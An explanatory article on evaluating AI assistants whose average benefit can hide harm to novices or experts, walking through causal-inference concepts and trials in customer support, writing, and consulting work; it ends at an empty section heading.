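# AI Systems That Help Skilled Users and Harm Novices: How Evaluations Can Detect Them

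## How a good average can hide harm to beginners

An AI assistant writes, advises, codes or explains on request while a person does the job. Companies and researchers usually evaluate one by comparing the average work of people who have it with that of similar people who don't. But the same assistant can help one person and mislead another, and their skill may be part of the reason. "Novice" and "expert" here refer to skill at a particular task, so a good surgeon can be a novice at drafting contracts.

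Suppose a company gives an assistant to 1,000 employees and marks their work out of 100. The 700 experts gain 10 points each, or 7,000 in total, and the 300 novices lose 12 points each, or 3,600 in total. The net gain is 3,400 points, an average of 3.4 per employee. This average makes the product look good, but the novices, who were already behind, would do better work without it. With this mix of staff, the average would still be positive if the novices lost 23 points each.

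### Two scores for every person

A person gains from the AI if they score higher with it than they would have scored without it on the same task at the same time, and loses if they score lower. Statisticians call these two scores potential outcomes. If $Y(1)$ is a person's score with the AI and $Y(0)$ is their score without it, the effect of the AI on that person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$.

An employee who wrote this morning's report with the assistant did not also write it without the assistant, so nobody can observe both results. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He gave the example of a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Nobody can observe how that child would have scored after spending the same year on the standard course. The statistical solution is to estimate averages over many people instead of the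 effect on each person.

The average effect is the mean of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ over everyone. A subgroup effect is the mean of the same difference within one group, such as the novices. A weighted sum links them, in which each group's weight $p$ is its share of the people:

$$\text{average effect} = p_{\text{experts}} \times \text{effect on experts} + p_{\text{novices}} \times \text{effect on novices}$$

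For the company this is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−12) = 7 − 3.6 = 3.4.

Anyone who knows the two subgroup effects can calculate the average, but they can't work backward from the average alone, because infinitely many pairs of effects produce +3.4. The average also depends on each group's share of users, so the same assistant would have a different average in a company with a different mix of users.

Reporting a separate average for each group shows the differences between groups but still hides the variation within each one, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) points out. A mean loss of 12 among novices could come from half of them losing 24 and the other half losing nothing. Holland suggested estimating the effect in several subpopulations. If the estimates truly differ, the effect cannot be the same for everyone. If they agree, a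 constant effect becomes plausible but remains unproved.

### Why chance should decide who gets the AI

Suppose the experts average 70 without the assistant and 80 with it, while the novices average 40 without it and 28 with it. If employees can choose whether to use the assistant, and every expert does while every novice declines, users will average 80 and non-users 40. Most of that 40-point difference is the 30-point lead the experts already had, so comparing the two groups makes the assistant look more helpful than it is.

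In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups are alike on average before anyone starts. Each half of the company would contain about 350 experts and 150 novices. The half with the assistant would average 64.4 and the half without it 61, and the difference is the true average effect of 3.4. The same comparison among the novices alone gives 28 against 40, a loss of 12. (A real trial lands near these figures, not exactly on them, because chance never balances two groups perfectly. The smaller the group, the rougher the estimate.)

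For the novice comparison, researchers have to identify the novices before the trial begins. Baseline skill is how well a person does the task before getting the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, advises researchers to measure baseline skill before assigning anyone to a group, using a test as well as people's own ratings of their competence. If researchers sorted people by their final scores instead, a novice whom the AI helped might count as an expert and an expert whom it misled might count as a novice, so the comparison would no longer be between the same kinds of people.

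Trials also measure their results in different units, from exam marks to monthly profit. To compare them, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the mean. If the SD in the company is 20 points, the average effect of +3.4 is 0.17 SD, which most people would call small. The novices' loss is 0.6 SD, which in a bell-shaped distribution would move someone from the middle to about 27th from the bottom out of 100 people.

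### Four patterns behind the same average

An effect is heterogeneous if it differs between people or groups. When a trial's results are sorted by skill, they can fall into four patterns: everyone gains equally, novices gain more, experts gain more, or one group gains while the other loses (a crossover). The company's average effect is +3.4 in every row below. Crossover has two rows because either group can be the one that loses.

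| Pattern | Effect on experts | Effect on novices | Gap between experts and novices (30 without the AI) | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains equally | +3.4 | +3.4 | 30 | Nobody |
| Novices gain more | +1 | +9 | 22 | Nobody |
| Experts gain more | +4 | +2 | 32 | Nobody |
| Crossover, novices lose | +10 | −12 | 52 | Novices |
| Crossover, experts lose | −2 | +16 | 12 | Experts |

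The pattern seems to depend on the type of work. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that novices tend to benefit more on simple tasks, but that studies have produced conflicting results about who benefits more on complex ones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a real case of crossover, from a randomized trial in Kenya.

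Medical statisticians have long distinguished effects that vary in size from effects that change sign. Bi and colleagues explain that when the only question is whether a treatment beats no treatment, a single recommendation can work for everybody if effects differ only in size, but not if they change sign. Differences in size can also matter once the assistant's price and the time it takes to learn are counted. If these offset 3 points of gain per person, the "experts gain more" row would no longer justify buying the assistant for novices, who gain 2.

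The table also shows that a gap can widen without harming anyone. When experts gain 4 and novices gain 2, the assistant is gap-widening, but everyone does better work. Ceci and Papierno (2005) argued in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* that many programmes open to all children widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged ones. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *mind the gap*, a summary of that work, gives the example of "Sesame Street". Its makers hoped above all to help poor and minority preschoolers, but five years after the launch, studies found that middle-class viewers had gained more. The better-off children watched more often, and their parents reinforced the lessons with books and games. The smaller gains among poor children are not evidence that the programme set them back.

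A wider gap may still be a fair concern, for instance where pay or promotion goes to whoever ranks highest, but it is a separate concern and needs its own measurement. A shrinking gap can also be mistaken for progress. In the last row, the gap falls from 30 points to 12 partly because the experts got worse.

### Worse work now, weaker ability later

So far, the score has measured assisted performance, which is work done with the AI available. Harm can appear in this score immediately, when a novice follows the assistant's poor advice and does worse work than they would have otherwise.

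Harm can also come later, in unassisted performance, which is how well the same people do without the AI after using it for a while. Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) describe performance as what people visibly do during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that lets them keep a skill and apply it on their own. Their example is a student who crams the night before an exam, does well and remembers little afterwards.

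A trainee's unassisted score can rise even when an AI assistant is slowing her learning. Suppose a trainee scores 40 in January and would reach 55 by June if she worked without the assistant. She works with it instead, and in June she scores 60 with it and 48 without it. Her manager is pleased with the 60, and she can see that 48 is better than 40, but neither can see that her unassisted score would have been 7 points higher if she had never used the assistant. Detecting that loss requires comparing her with similar trainees who never had the assistant, tested in June under the same conditions.

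Those 7 points may not matter much if the assistant is always available and always right, but they matter a good deal when the task was meant to teach or when someone has to catch the assistant's mistakes. *The generative paradox* (2026) describes the second outcome of assistance as what people can "understand, challenge, repair, and reproduce" once the help changes or disappears. The harm is not inevitable, because a tool that makes people reason through a problem could leave them more capable than they would have been, even if it slows them down while they use it.

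Studies mix up immediate task success and learning. Yan and colleagues point to a pooled analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning" but reported a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations in "academic performance". They think this gain probably reflects immediate success at the task. If so, the students could have learned more, the same or less.

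### How the harm escapes notice

A good average can hide harm to beginners partly because their AI-assisted work looks fine. Clumsy structure and missing steps used to show that a memo was a novice's work, but an assistant fixes these whether or not the recommendation is sound. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of scores that rise through "superficial fluency or verbosity". A grader who rewards clear prose could record a gain for a memo that a grader who checks the recommendation would mark down.

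Asking users does not solve this, because they face Holland's problem too. They see how the work went with the assistant but have to imagine how it would have gone without it, and people are poor at estimating such differences. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study with 1,237 participants, found that people expected AI to make simple mental tasks significantly faster, although the measured times did not differ. They showed no such bias about help from another human. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people were similarly overoptimistic about both time and effort. Those results concern simple tasks, where there is little to gain. *The generative paradox* cites two studies of logical reasoning with 698 participants, in which AI improved accuracy but people still substantially overestimated how well they had done.

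People can keep misjudging themselves after they stop using the tool. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored by how many of 64 discs they held at the end. Players with an AI assistant averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for players without one. Once the assistant was removed, the advantage was no longer reliable, but the players who had used it still rated their own success higher than the others did. Among those who had used it, players who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). Weaker players may have relied on the assistant more, so this does not prove that it made anyone worse, but it does make a high assisted score a bad guide to what a person can do alone. All these findings are about users in general, so they give reason to distrust self-reports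 but do not show whether novices misjudge themselves more than experts do.

Reporting only one number is risky because "mean effects can mask harm to subgroups", according to the trial guidelines. This problem is older than AI. In *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes reanalysed a randomized trial of welfare reform in Connecticut and found large differences in effect that the mean had concealed. Splitting the women by whether they had dropped out of school did not reveal these differences, so the choice of subgroups matters. Similarly, a report on an AI assistant that splits users by age or department but not by baseline skill could miss harm to novices.

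### A benchmark tests the model alone

Most published scores for AI systems come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers by itself. No person does the task, so there is no $Y(1)$ or $Y(0)$, and no group of novices to examine separately. A score of 90% therefore does not show the difference between an expert who recognises the wrong answers and may benefit from nearly all the others, and a novice who cannot tell which answers are wrong and may act on all of them.

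Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that capability is a poor proxy for human impact because outcomes depend on the user, the context and the course of the conversation. Their benchmark runs six-turn conversations between the model under test and a simulated user. A second model then judges whether the assistant behaved well, for example by guiding a student's reasoning rather than handing over the finished work. This can flag behaviour likely to hurt learners, but a simulated user has no skill to build or lose. Measuring the effect on novices still requires comparing real novices who use the assistant with others who don't.

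## Customer support: novices gain most and the best agents slip slightly

An early comparison of this kind, in customer support, found that novices gained a lot and the few signs of harm were among experts. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 human support agents at a company that sells business software to small US firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered typed questions about payroll, taxes and login problems. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

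The assistant, which used OpenAI's language model GPT-3, monitored the chat and suggested replies that only the agent could see, sometimes with a link to a technical document. Agents could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

The main outcome was the number of issues an agent resolved per hour, which combines speed and quality. Before they got the assistant, agents handled about 2.4 chats an hour and solved the customer's problem in 82% of them, so they resolved just under two issues an hour.

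### How a staggered rollout can reveal an effect

The company did not assign the assistant at random. Agents started using it at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because the budget for accounts was limited and the two trainers could run only a few three-hour introductory sessions each week. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. About 5% of a typical team had the assistant in October 2020, and about 70% had it by January 2021.

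In a staggered rollout like this, people who are still waiting for the assistant can be the comparison group. Suppose Ana gets the assistant in November and her teammate Ben gets it in January. Between October and December, Ana goes from 2.0 to 2.5 issues an hour and Ben goes from 1.8 to 2.0. Ben doesn't have the assistant yet, so his gain of 0.2 must come from something else, such as practice or easier questions. Subtracting it from Ana's gain of 0.5 gives an estimated effect of 0.3 issues an hour. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

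Brynjolfsson and colleagues did the same for thousands of agents at once with a regression:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the output of agent $i$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between agents, $\delta_t$ for whatever affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season, and $X_{it}$ for the agent's months in the job. $AI_{it}$ is 1 if the agent has the assistant that month and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ is the estimated effect of having the assistant. The last term, $\varepsilon_{it}$, is everything else that affects output.

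The method assumes that Ana and Ben would have improved by the same amount if neither had the assistant ("parallel trends"). They can start at different levels, and agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. But if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway, the estimated effect of the assistant would include that improvement. The method also assumes that agents don't change how they work because they expect the assistant soon, and that those who have it don't pass its tips to those who are waiting. To estimate the effect on novices, the trends have to be parallel among novices too.

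Managers' choices about when agents started using the assistant don't seem to have inflated the result. When the researchers predicted each agent's start date from the date the first person on their team started, the estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues an hour. Statistical methods that let the effect differ between early and late starters produced estimates from 0.22 to 0.58, or roughly 11% to 29%. The evidence that the assistant helped on average is fairly strong, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

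There was also a randomized pilot with about 50 agents. The researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the assistant with all the agents who didn't have it yet, and found a gain of 0.20.

### Novices gained most, by either measure

On average, agents with the assistant resolved 0.30 more issues an hour, a gain of 15%. Almost all of this gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

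The researchers identified novices by skill and, separately, by tenure (months in the job). To measure skill, they ranked agents against others at the same employer on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over the previous three months. The two halves of this table come from separate analyses, so the groups in a row are not the same people.

| Skill before the AI | Change in issues resolved per hour | Tenure when the AI arrived | Change in issues resolved per hour |
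|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.53 | Under 1 month | +0.71 |
| Second fifth | +0.32 | 1–2 months | +0.39 |
| Middle fifth | +0.30 | 3–6 months | +0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.26 | 7–12 months | +0.34 |
| Highest fifth | +0.02 | Over 12 months | +0.03 |

The gain for the lowest-skilled fifth is 36%. The estimates for the highest-skilled fifth and for agents with over a year of tenure are too close to zero to show an effect. The skill analysis adjusts for tenure and vice versa, so weak agents seem to benefit even if they aren't new, and new agents even if they aren't weak.

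These figures replace the estimates in the 2023 working paper, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers.

The assistant also seems to have helped agents become good at the job sooner. After two months, agents who had it from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour, a rate that agents who never had it took eight to ten months to reach. By this measure the assistant clearly narrows the gap between novices and experienced agents, and nobody appears to do worse.

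### The best agents got slightly worse at solving problems

The near-zero result for the best agents combines a slight increase in chats per hour with a drop in the share of customers' problems they solved. Their customers were also less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe both declines as small but statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce, and show them on charts without printing the figures. Quality also fell slightly among agents with more than a year of tenure.

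The company used an algorithm to judge whether an agent had solved a customer's problem, based on the text of the chat and the customer's later contacts. It measured satisfaction by surveying randomly selected customers and subtracting the percentage who would not recommend the agent from the percentage who would.

This kind of harm is easy to miss. Suppose an expert handles 3.0 chats an hour and solves 90% of them, which is 2.7 resolved issues an hour. With the assistant, she handles 3.1 and solves 87%, which is still about 2.7. A manager who tracks only chats per hour or resolved issues per hour would miss that 13 customers in 100 now leave with their problem unsolved, up from 10. The manager would need to measure quality separately from speed, and look at the best agents separately from the rest.

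Part of the decline could be regression to the mean, since agents who rank highest after a few good months tend to slip back anyway. The researchers plotted issues resolved per hour and found that output rose at every skill level, which is evidence against this explanation for their main result. But they published no such check for the two quality measures.

### Spreading the best agents' habits

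The proposed explanation for the novices' gains is that the assistant passes on what the best agents do. The AI supplier trained the model further on the company's past chats, labelled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Weak agents therefore get suggestions modelled on strong agents' replies, but strong agents have little to learn from suggestions that resemble what they already write. The suggestions might even distract strong agents, or they might accept an adequate suggestion when they would have written a better reply themselves.

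If this is right, agents who followed the suggestions more closely should have gained more, and they did. On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month gained about 10%, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. However, agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who expected to benefit may have followed it more.

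Chats by the weakest and strongest fifths of agents were also more alike with the assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity in meaning and style was 0.55 without it and 0.61 with it, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. The assistant also saved more time on problems that a particular agent rarely saw (about 14%) than on those the agent saw most often (10%). These results fit the idea that the assistant supplies knowledge people lack, although changes in what customers ask about could also affect how similar the chats are.

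The explanation for the best agents' decline is weaker. They followed suggestions about as often as everyone else, and their use of suggestions grew just as quickly, even though the quality of their work was falling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think they may have relied on the assistant too much. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the study doesn't separate suggestions that agents copied from those they edited, so the best agents might instead have failed to adapt the suggestions to their own expertise.

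The decline could also hurt novices later, because future versions of the assistant will be trained on the best agents' chats. If experts stop working out their own answers, there will be fewer good new answers to pass on. The study found no sign of this in the short run. Agents who started later, with a more recently updated model, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

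### What agents could do when the assistant crashed

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, and these outages provided a rough test of how agents who were used to it performed alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that chats during outages were still 15% to 25% shorter than before the assistant arrived, which suggests that agents had not only been copying its suggestions. The time saved tended to be larger after several months of use. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start saved time during outages, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. This is consistent with people learning good replies by trying them and seeing how customers react.

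The evidence is encouraging but uncertain. Outages were rare, so the estimates vary a lot from one period to the next. The appendix also shows that chats in this comparison were already getting about 2 minutes shorter before agents had the assistant, which casts doubt on the assumption of parallel trends. Some of the later reductions are about 8 minutes, so the earlier trend probably doesn't explain all of them.

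The test also leaves out the two things that matter most for detecting harm, whether chats solved the problem and how results differed by agents' skill. It measures only the length of chats, because the company did not record whether each one solved the problem. It divides agents by how closely they followed suggestions, so it can't show whether novices kept their gains or whether experts had become worse at working alone.

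### A randomized trial at Alibaba found larger losses among top agents

A newer study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 support agents at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. All of them had been in the job for less than a year, so the "experts" here are the best of a fairly new group. About half, chosen at random, got an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen language models. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

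On average, agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

But when the researchers grouped agents by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial, they found that ratings rose by 0.81 points for the weakest fifth and fell by 0.28 for the best fifth. Among the best fifth, the share of ratings with only one or two stars rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of customers who came back within three days rose by 0.9 points. These agents still identified problems 3.9% faster, so a measure of speed would again have shown an improvement.

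The changes in ratings may be overstated. The regression behind them has no term for how each fifth would have changed without the assistant, so regression to the mean could appear as an effect of the AI. The estimated gain for the weakest fifth (0.81) is almost the same as the simple before-and-after change among those who got the assistant (0.80), which is one reason to suspect this. The rise in repeat contacts is less likely to have this problem, because the researchers didn't use repeat contacts to rank the agents, but it is also much smaller.

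Ni and colleagues looked for reasons the best agents might do worse. These agents used suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the weakest fifth, so heavy reliance doesn't seem to be the cause. Their suggestions weren't noticeably worse either. The researchers favor the explanation that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several customers at once. They estimate that if the best agents used it in every chat, their time away from a given customer would rise by 27% and their replies would take 9% longer. The 27% estimate is weakly significant, and the researchers describe the evidence only as consistent with disruption. If they are right, more accurate suggestions might not solve the problem, because the harm comes from how agents divide their attention.

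### From suggesting replies to running the chat

Both assistants are old by the standards of late 2026. The data on the GPT-3 system end in June 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the Alibaba trial is almost three years old. A better model might give experts suggestions worth following, or it might lead them to check its suggestions less.

Some newer systems also change the job itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an Alibaba trial from August 2024 with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats it was eligible to handle and answered the other customers themselves. Someone who is good at answering customers may not be good at noticing an AI agent's mistakes, so an evaluation of such a system would need to measure both skills, or it could put people in the wrong skill group.

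## Short writing and consulting tasks: weaker performers catch up until the AI is wrong

The customer support agents used their assistants for weeks or months. Other trials give people one or two assignments that take a few hours at most, so everyone does the same work and graders can compare the results directly. One of the first took place in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. For *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated professionals online and paid them to do two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. The participants included marketers, grant writers and managers. They wrote press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and most said the tasks were realistic.

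Everyone did the first task without AI. Then a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing which group the writer was in.

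People who weren't offered ChatGPT averaged 27 minutes on the second task. Those who were offered it finished about 11 minutes sooner, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it, and 10% to 20% of the comparison group apparently did.

The grade on the first task measures baseline skill. Among people without ChatGPT, those who scored one point higher on the first task scored about 0.41 points higher on the second. With ChatGPT, that lead shrank to 0.14 points. Weak writers' grades rose the most, while strong writers kept their high grades and saved about ten minutes. No skill group seems to have done worse with ChatGPT.

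Some of the weak writers' progress was regression to the mean, which also happened without AI. Grades are partly luck, and the correlation between two graders' scores for the same piece was only 0.44. Someone who starts two points below average is estimated to end up 0.8 points below their group's average without help and 0.3 points below it with ChatGPT, so only 0.5 points of the improvement is an effect of the AI.

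Weak writers caught up mostly because they submitted ChatGPT's writing. A third of the people with access said they had handed in its first answer unchanged. About half said they had edited it, but they spent only 3.3 minutes on average on the text after pasting it in, and those who edited longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output did. When two people submit nearly the same text, their own skill hardly affects the grade. This helps the weaker writer more, but both grades then depend on the quality of ChatGPT's text.

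### The gap between education levels mostly closes

College-educated professionals vary less in skill than the general public. To study a wider range of people, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The less educated group had a high school diploma but had completed less than half of a post-secondary program, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

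Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to read a short report with a figure and a table, work out what was wrong and write a reply proposing a solution. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded.

Access to the assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD. In the table, 0 is the average score of less educated people without AI.

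| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI (SD) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score with AI (SD) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause of the problem without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause of the problem with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |

The assistant closed about 75% of the gap in scores, and the remaining 0.14 SD could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. With AI, far more people in both groups found the cause of the problem, so the gains did not come only from better prose.

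But education is an indirect measure of skill. A capable person who left school early counts as less educated here, so the trial can't show what happened to the weakest performers in either group. Cruces and colleagues mention a British study by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia in which people with more and less education did equally well without AI, so there was no gap for AI to close.

As in the writing experiment, most people copied the AI's text. About 64% of the assistant's users pasted its text in full, and less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated users gave it somewhat more detailed instructions and more often mixed its text with their own, which may be why they stayed slightly ahead.

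Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without the assistant. Less educated people who had been given it scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. The more educated group's gain of 0.07 SD could be due to chance. Using the assistant therefore did not immediately harm unassisted performance, but people who had just read its diagnosis could repeat it. Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the higher scores learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

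Among people who asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who worked quickly and those who took longer scored similarly on the task itself (1.97 and 1.88 SD). But on the follow-up questions, the quick workers scored 0.07 SD and the slower ones 0.73 SD. A manager who saw only the written replies could not have told which employees understood what they had sent. People chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may just have been more diligent.

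### Consultants on both sides of the jagged frontier

In both of these trials, the AI was good at the task. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, also tested a task they had designed for the AI to get wrong. Their participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), mostly early in their careers, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 in mid-2023.

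The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides, even within the same project. A consultant who sees the AI do well on one task may therefore trust it with another that it does badly.

In a task within GPT-4's abilities, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by answering 18 questions, ranging from first ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more questions and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders scored their answers at about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI.

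All the consultants had already done a similar task without AI, developing a new drink, and the researchers split them at the median score. Both halves did better with GPT-4, and the bottom half improved more, though it is unclear how much more. BCG's own report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), gives gains of 43% for weaker consultants and 17% for the strongest. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the published paper, gives 31% and 11%.

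The larger problem is that these percentages don't subtract the change among consultants who never had GPT-4. According to MIT Sloan, the 43% and 17% are changes from the consultants' own scores on the first task, and the chart in the published paper makes the same kind of comparison. The writing experiment showed that weak starters partly catch up without any AI, and the same gain in points is also a larger percentage of a lower starting score.

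Candelon and colleagues add that scores varied much less with AI, but they based this on grades from GPT-4. On the human grades, scores varied slightly more among consultants with GPT-4 (an SD of 0.5 to 0.6 points) than among those without it (0.45). The weaker consultants probably gained more, but the evidence is less solid than in the writing experiment.

The other 373 consultants were given a task outside the frontier, advising the head of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested the case beforehand to make sure GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

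| Group | Chose the right brand | Coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 had a share of correct answers 19 percentage points lower than the group without it. The lesson seems to have lowered accuracy further, even though it included a warning not to rely heavily on GPT-4 for this kind of problem. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is only weakly significant, but Candelon and colleagues suspect that the lesson made people overconfident.

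These consultants were doing familiar work, part of their bonuses was at stake, and most of them could have solved the case alone. The trial is therefore strong evidence that an AI's mistakes can harm skilled people. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers used a single case, which they designed so that GPT-4 would fail. A newer model might solve that case but would still fail at other tasks.

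### Did weaker consultants lose more?

Nothing published establishes that weaker performers were harmed more when the AI was wrong. The 2026 paper does not break down the results of the clothing case by skill. Candelon and colleagues write that the harm appeared at every level of baseline skill and tended to be greater at lower levels, with a loss of 17% among the top performers, but they report no statistical test of the difference.

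A rough calculation suggests that such a test would have been inconclusive. The average loss in the 2023 report was 23%. If "top performers" means the top half, the bottom half must have lost about 29%. In percentage points, the bottom half would have lost about 24 and the top half about 14. With 373 consultants split by skill and access to AI, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 17 points, so chance could easily explain it.

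The published paper reports that consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely than longer-serving colleagues to choose the right brand. That figure covers all the newer consultants, including those without AI, so it shows that they found the case harder, not that the AI hurt them more.

Research on law students raises the opposite possibility, that AI harms the strongest performers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a study of law school exams by Choi and Schwarcz (2024) in which the weakest students gained enormously from AI and stronger students did worse. That would be a crossover in which experts do worse, as at Alibaba. Cruces and colleagues list another study of law students, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), among those that found larger gains for people who started out weaker. Both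 studies found that weaker students gained more, but they don't show whether the strongest usually do worse with AI.

### Doing another profession's work

An expert in business strategy may be a novice at data science. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested whether ChatGPT could help BCG consultants do data scientists' work. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The others got 20 minutes of training in how to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

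Each consultant then worked on two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were writing code to clean up data, judging whether statistical results were meaningful, and building a tool to predict sports results. ChatGPT could not complete any of them alone. Data scientists did the same tasks without AI, and their average score was the benchmark.

In BCG's *Pushing GenAI's Limits to Expand Capabilities* (2024), consultants with ChatGPT outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. As a group, they reached 86% of the data scientists' benchmark on coding, which implies about 37% for consultants without ChatGPT.

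Consultants who already had some coding experience matched the data scientists on coding and statistics, though not on prediction. The statistics task involved no coding, according to a press release from BCG (2024). Daniel Sack, one of the researchers, thinks learning to code teaches people to break a problem into parts they can test. These consultants may have outscored complete beginners without ChatGPT too, so their high scores don't prove that they gained more from it.

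Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the people who had used it did better than the others, even though their earlier work had been much better. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes people stronger only while they wear it. The result shows no detectable extra learning among the people who had used ChatGPT, but it also gives no sign that anyone's ability declined.

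The consultants who used ChatGPT also ended up worse than the comparison group at guessing which problems it could solve. A few hours of mostly successful use had left them overconfident in it, which could make them easier to mislead on a task beyond its abilities. Dropout weakens the trial, since only 487 of its 986 consultants submitted work. If having ChatGPT affected who gave up, the finishers in the two groups may not have been comparable.

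A smaller study suggests that it matters how close the task is to a person's usual job. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes research by Bojinov and colleagues in which 78 employees of IG Group, a derivatives trading company, used AI to plan and write investing articles for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts, who do this as part of their job, 26 worked in marketing, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers.

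All three groups scored between 4.05 and 4.18 out of 5 for planning the articles. For writing them, the web analysts averaged 3.96 and the marketing staff 3.92, but the technology specialists averaged only 3.42. The researchers think the marketing staff knew enough about this kind of writing to find what they needed in the AI's answers and fill the gaps, while the technology specialists did not. All of these scores are for work done with AI, so they show how well each group did with it but not how much it helped them. The expert average is also uncertain because there were only 12 web analysts.

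### Polished answers from capable people

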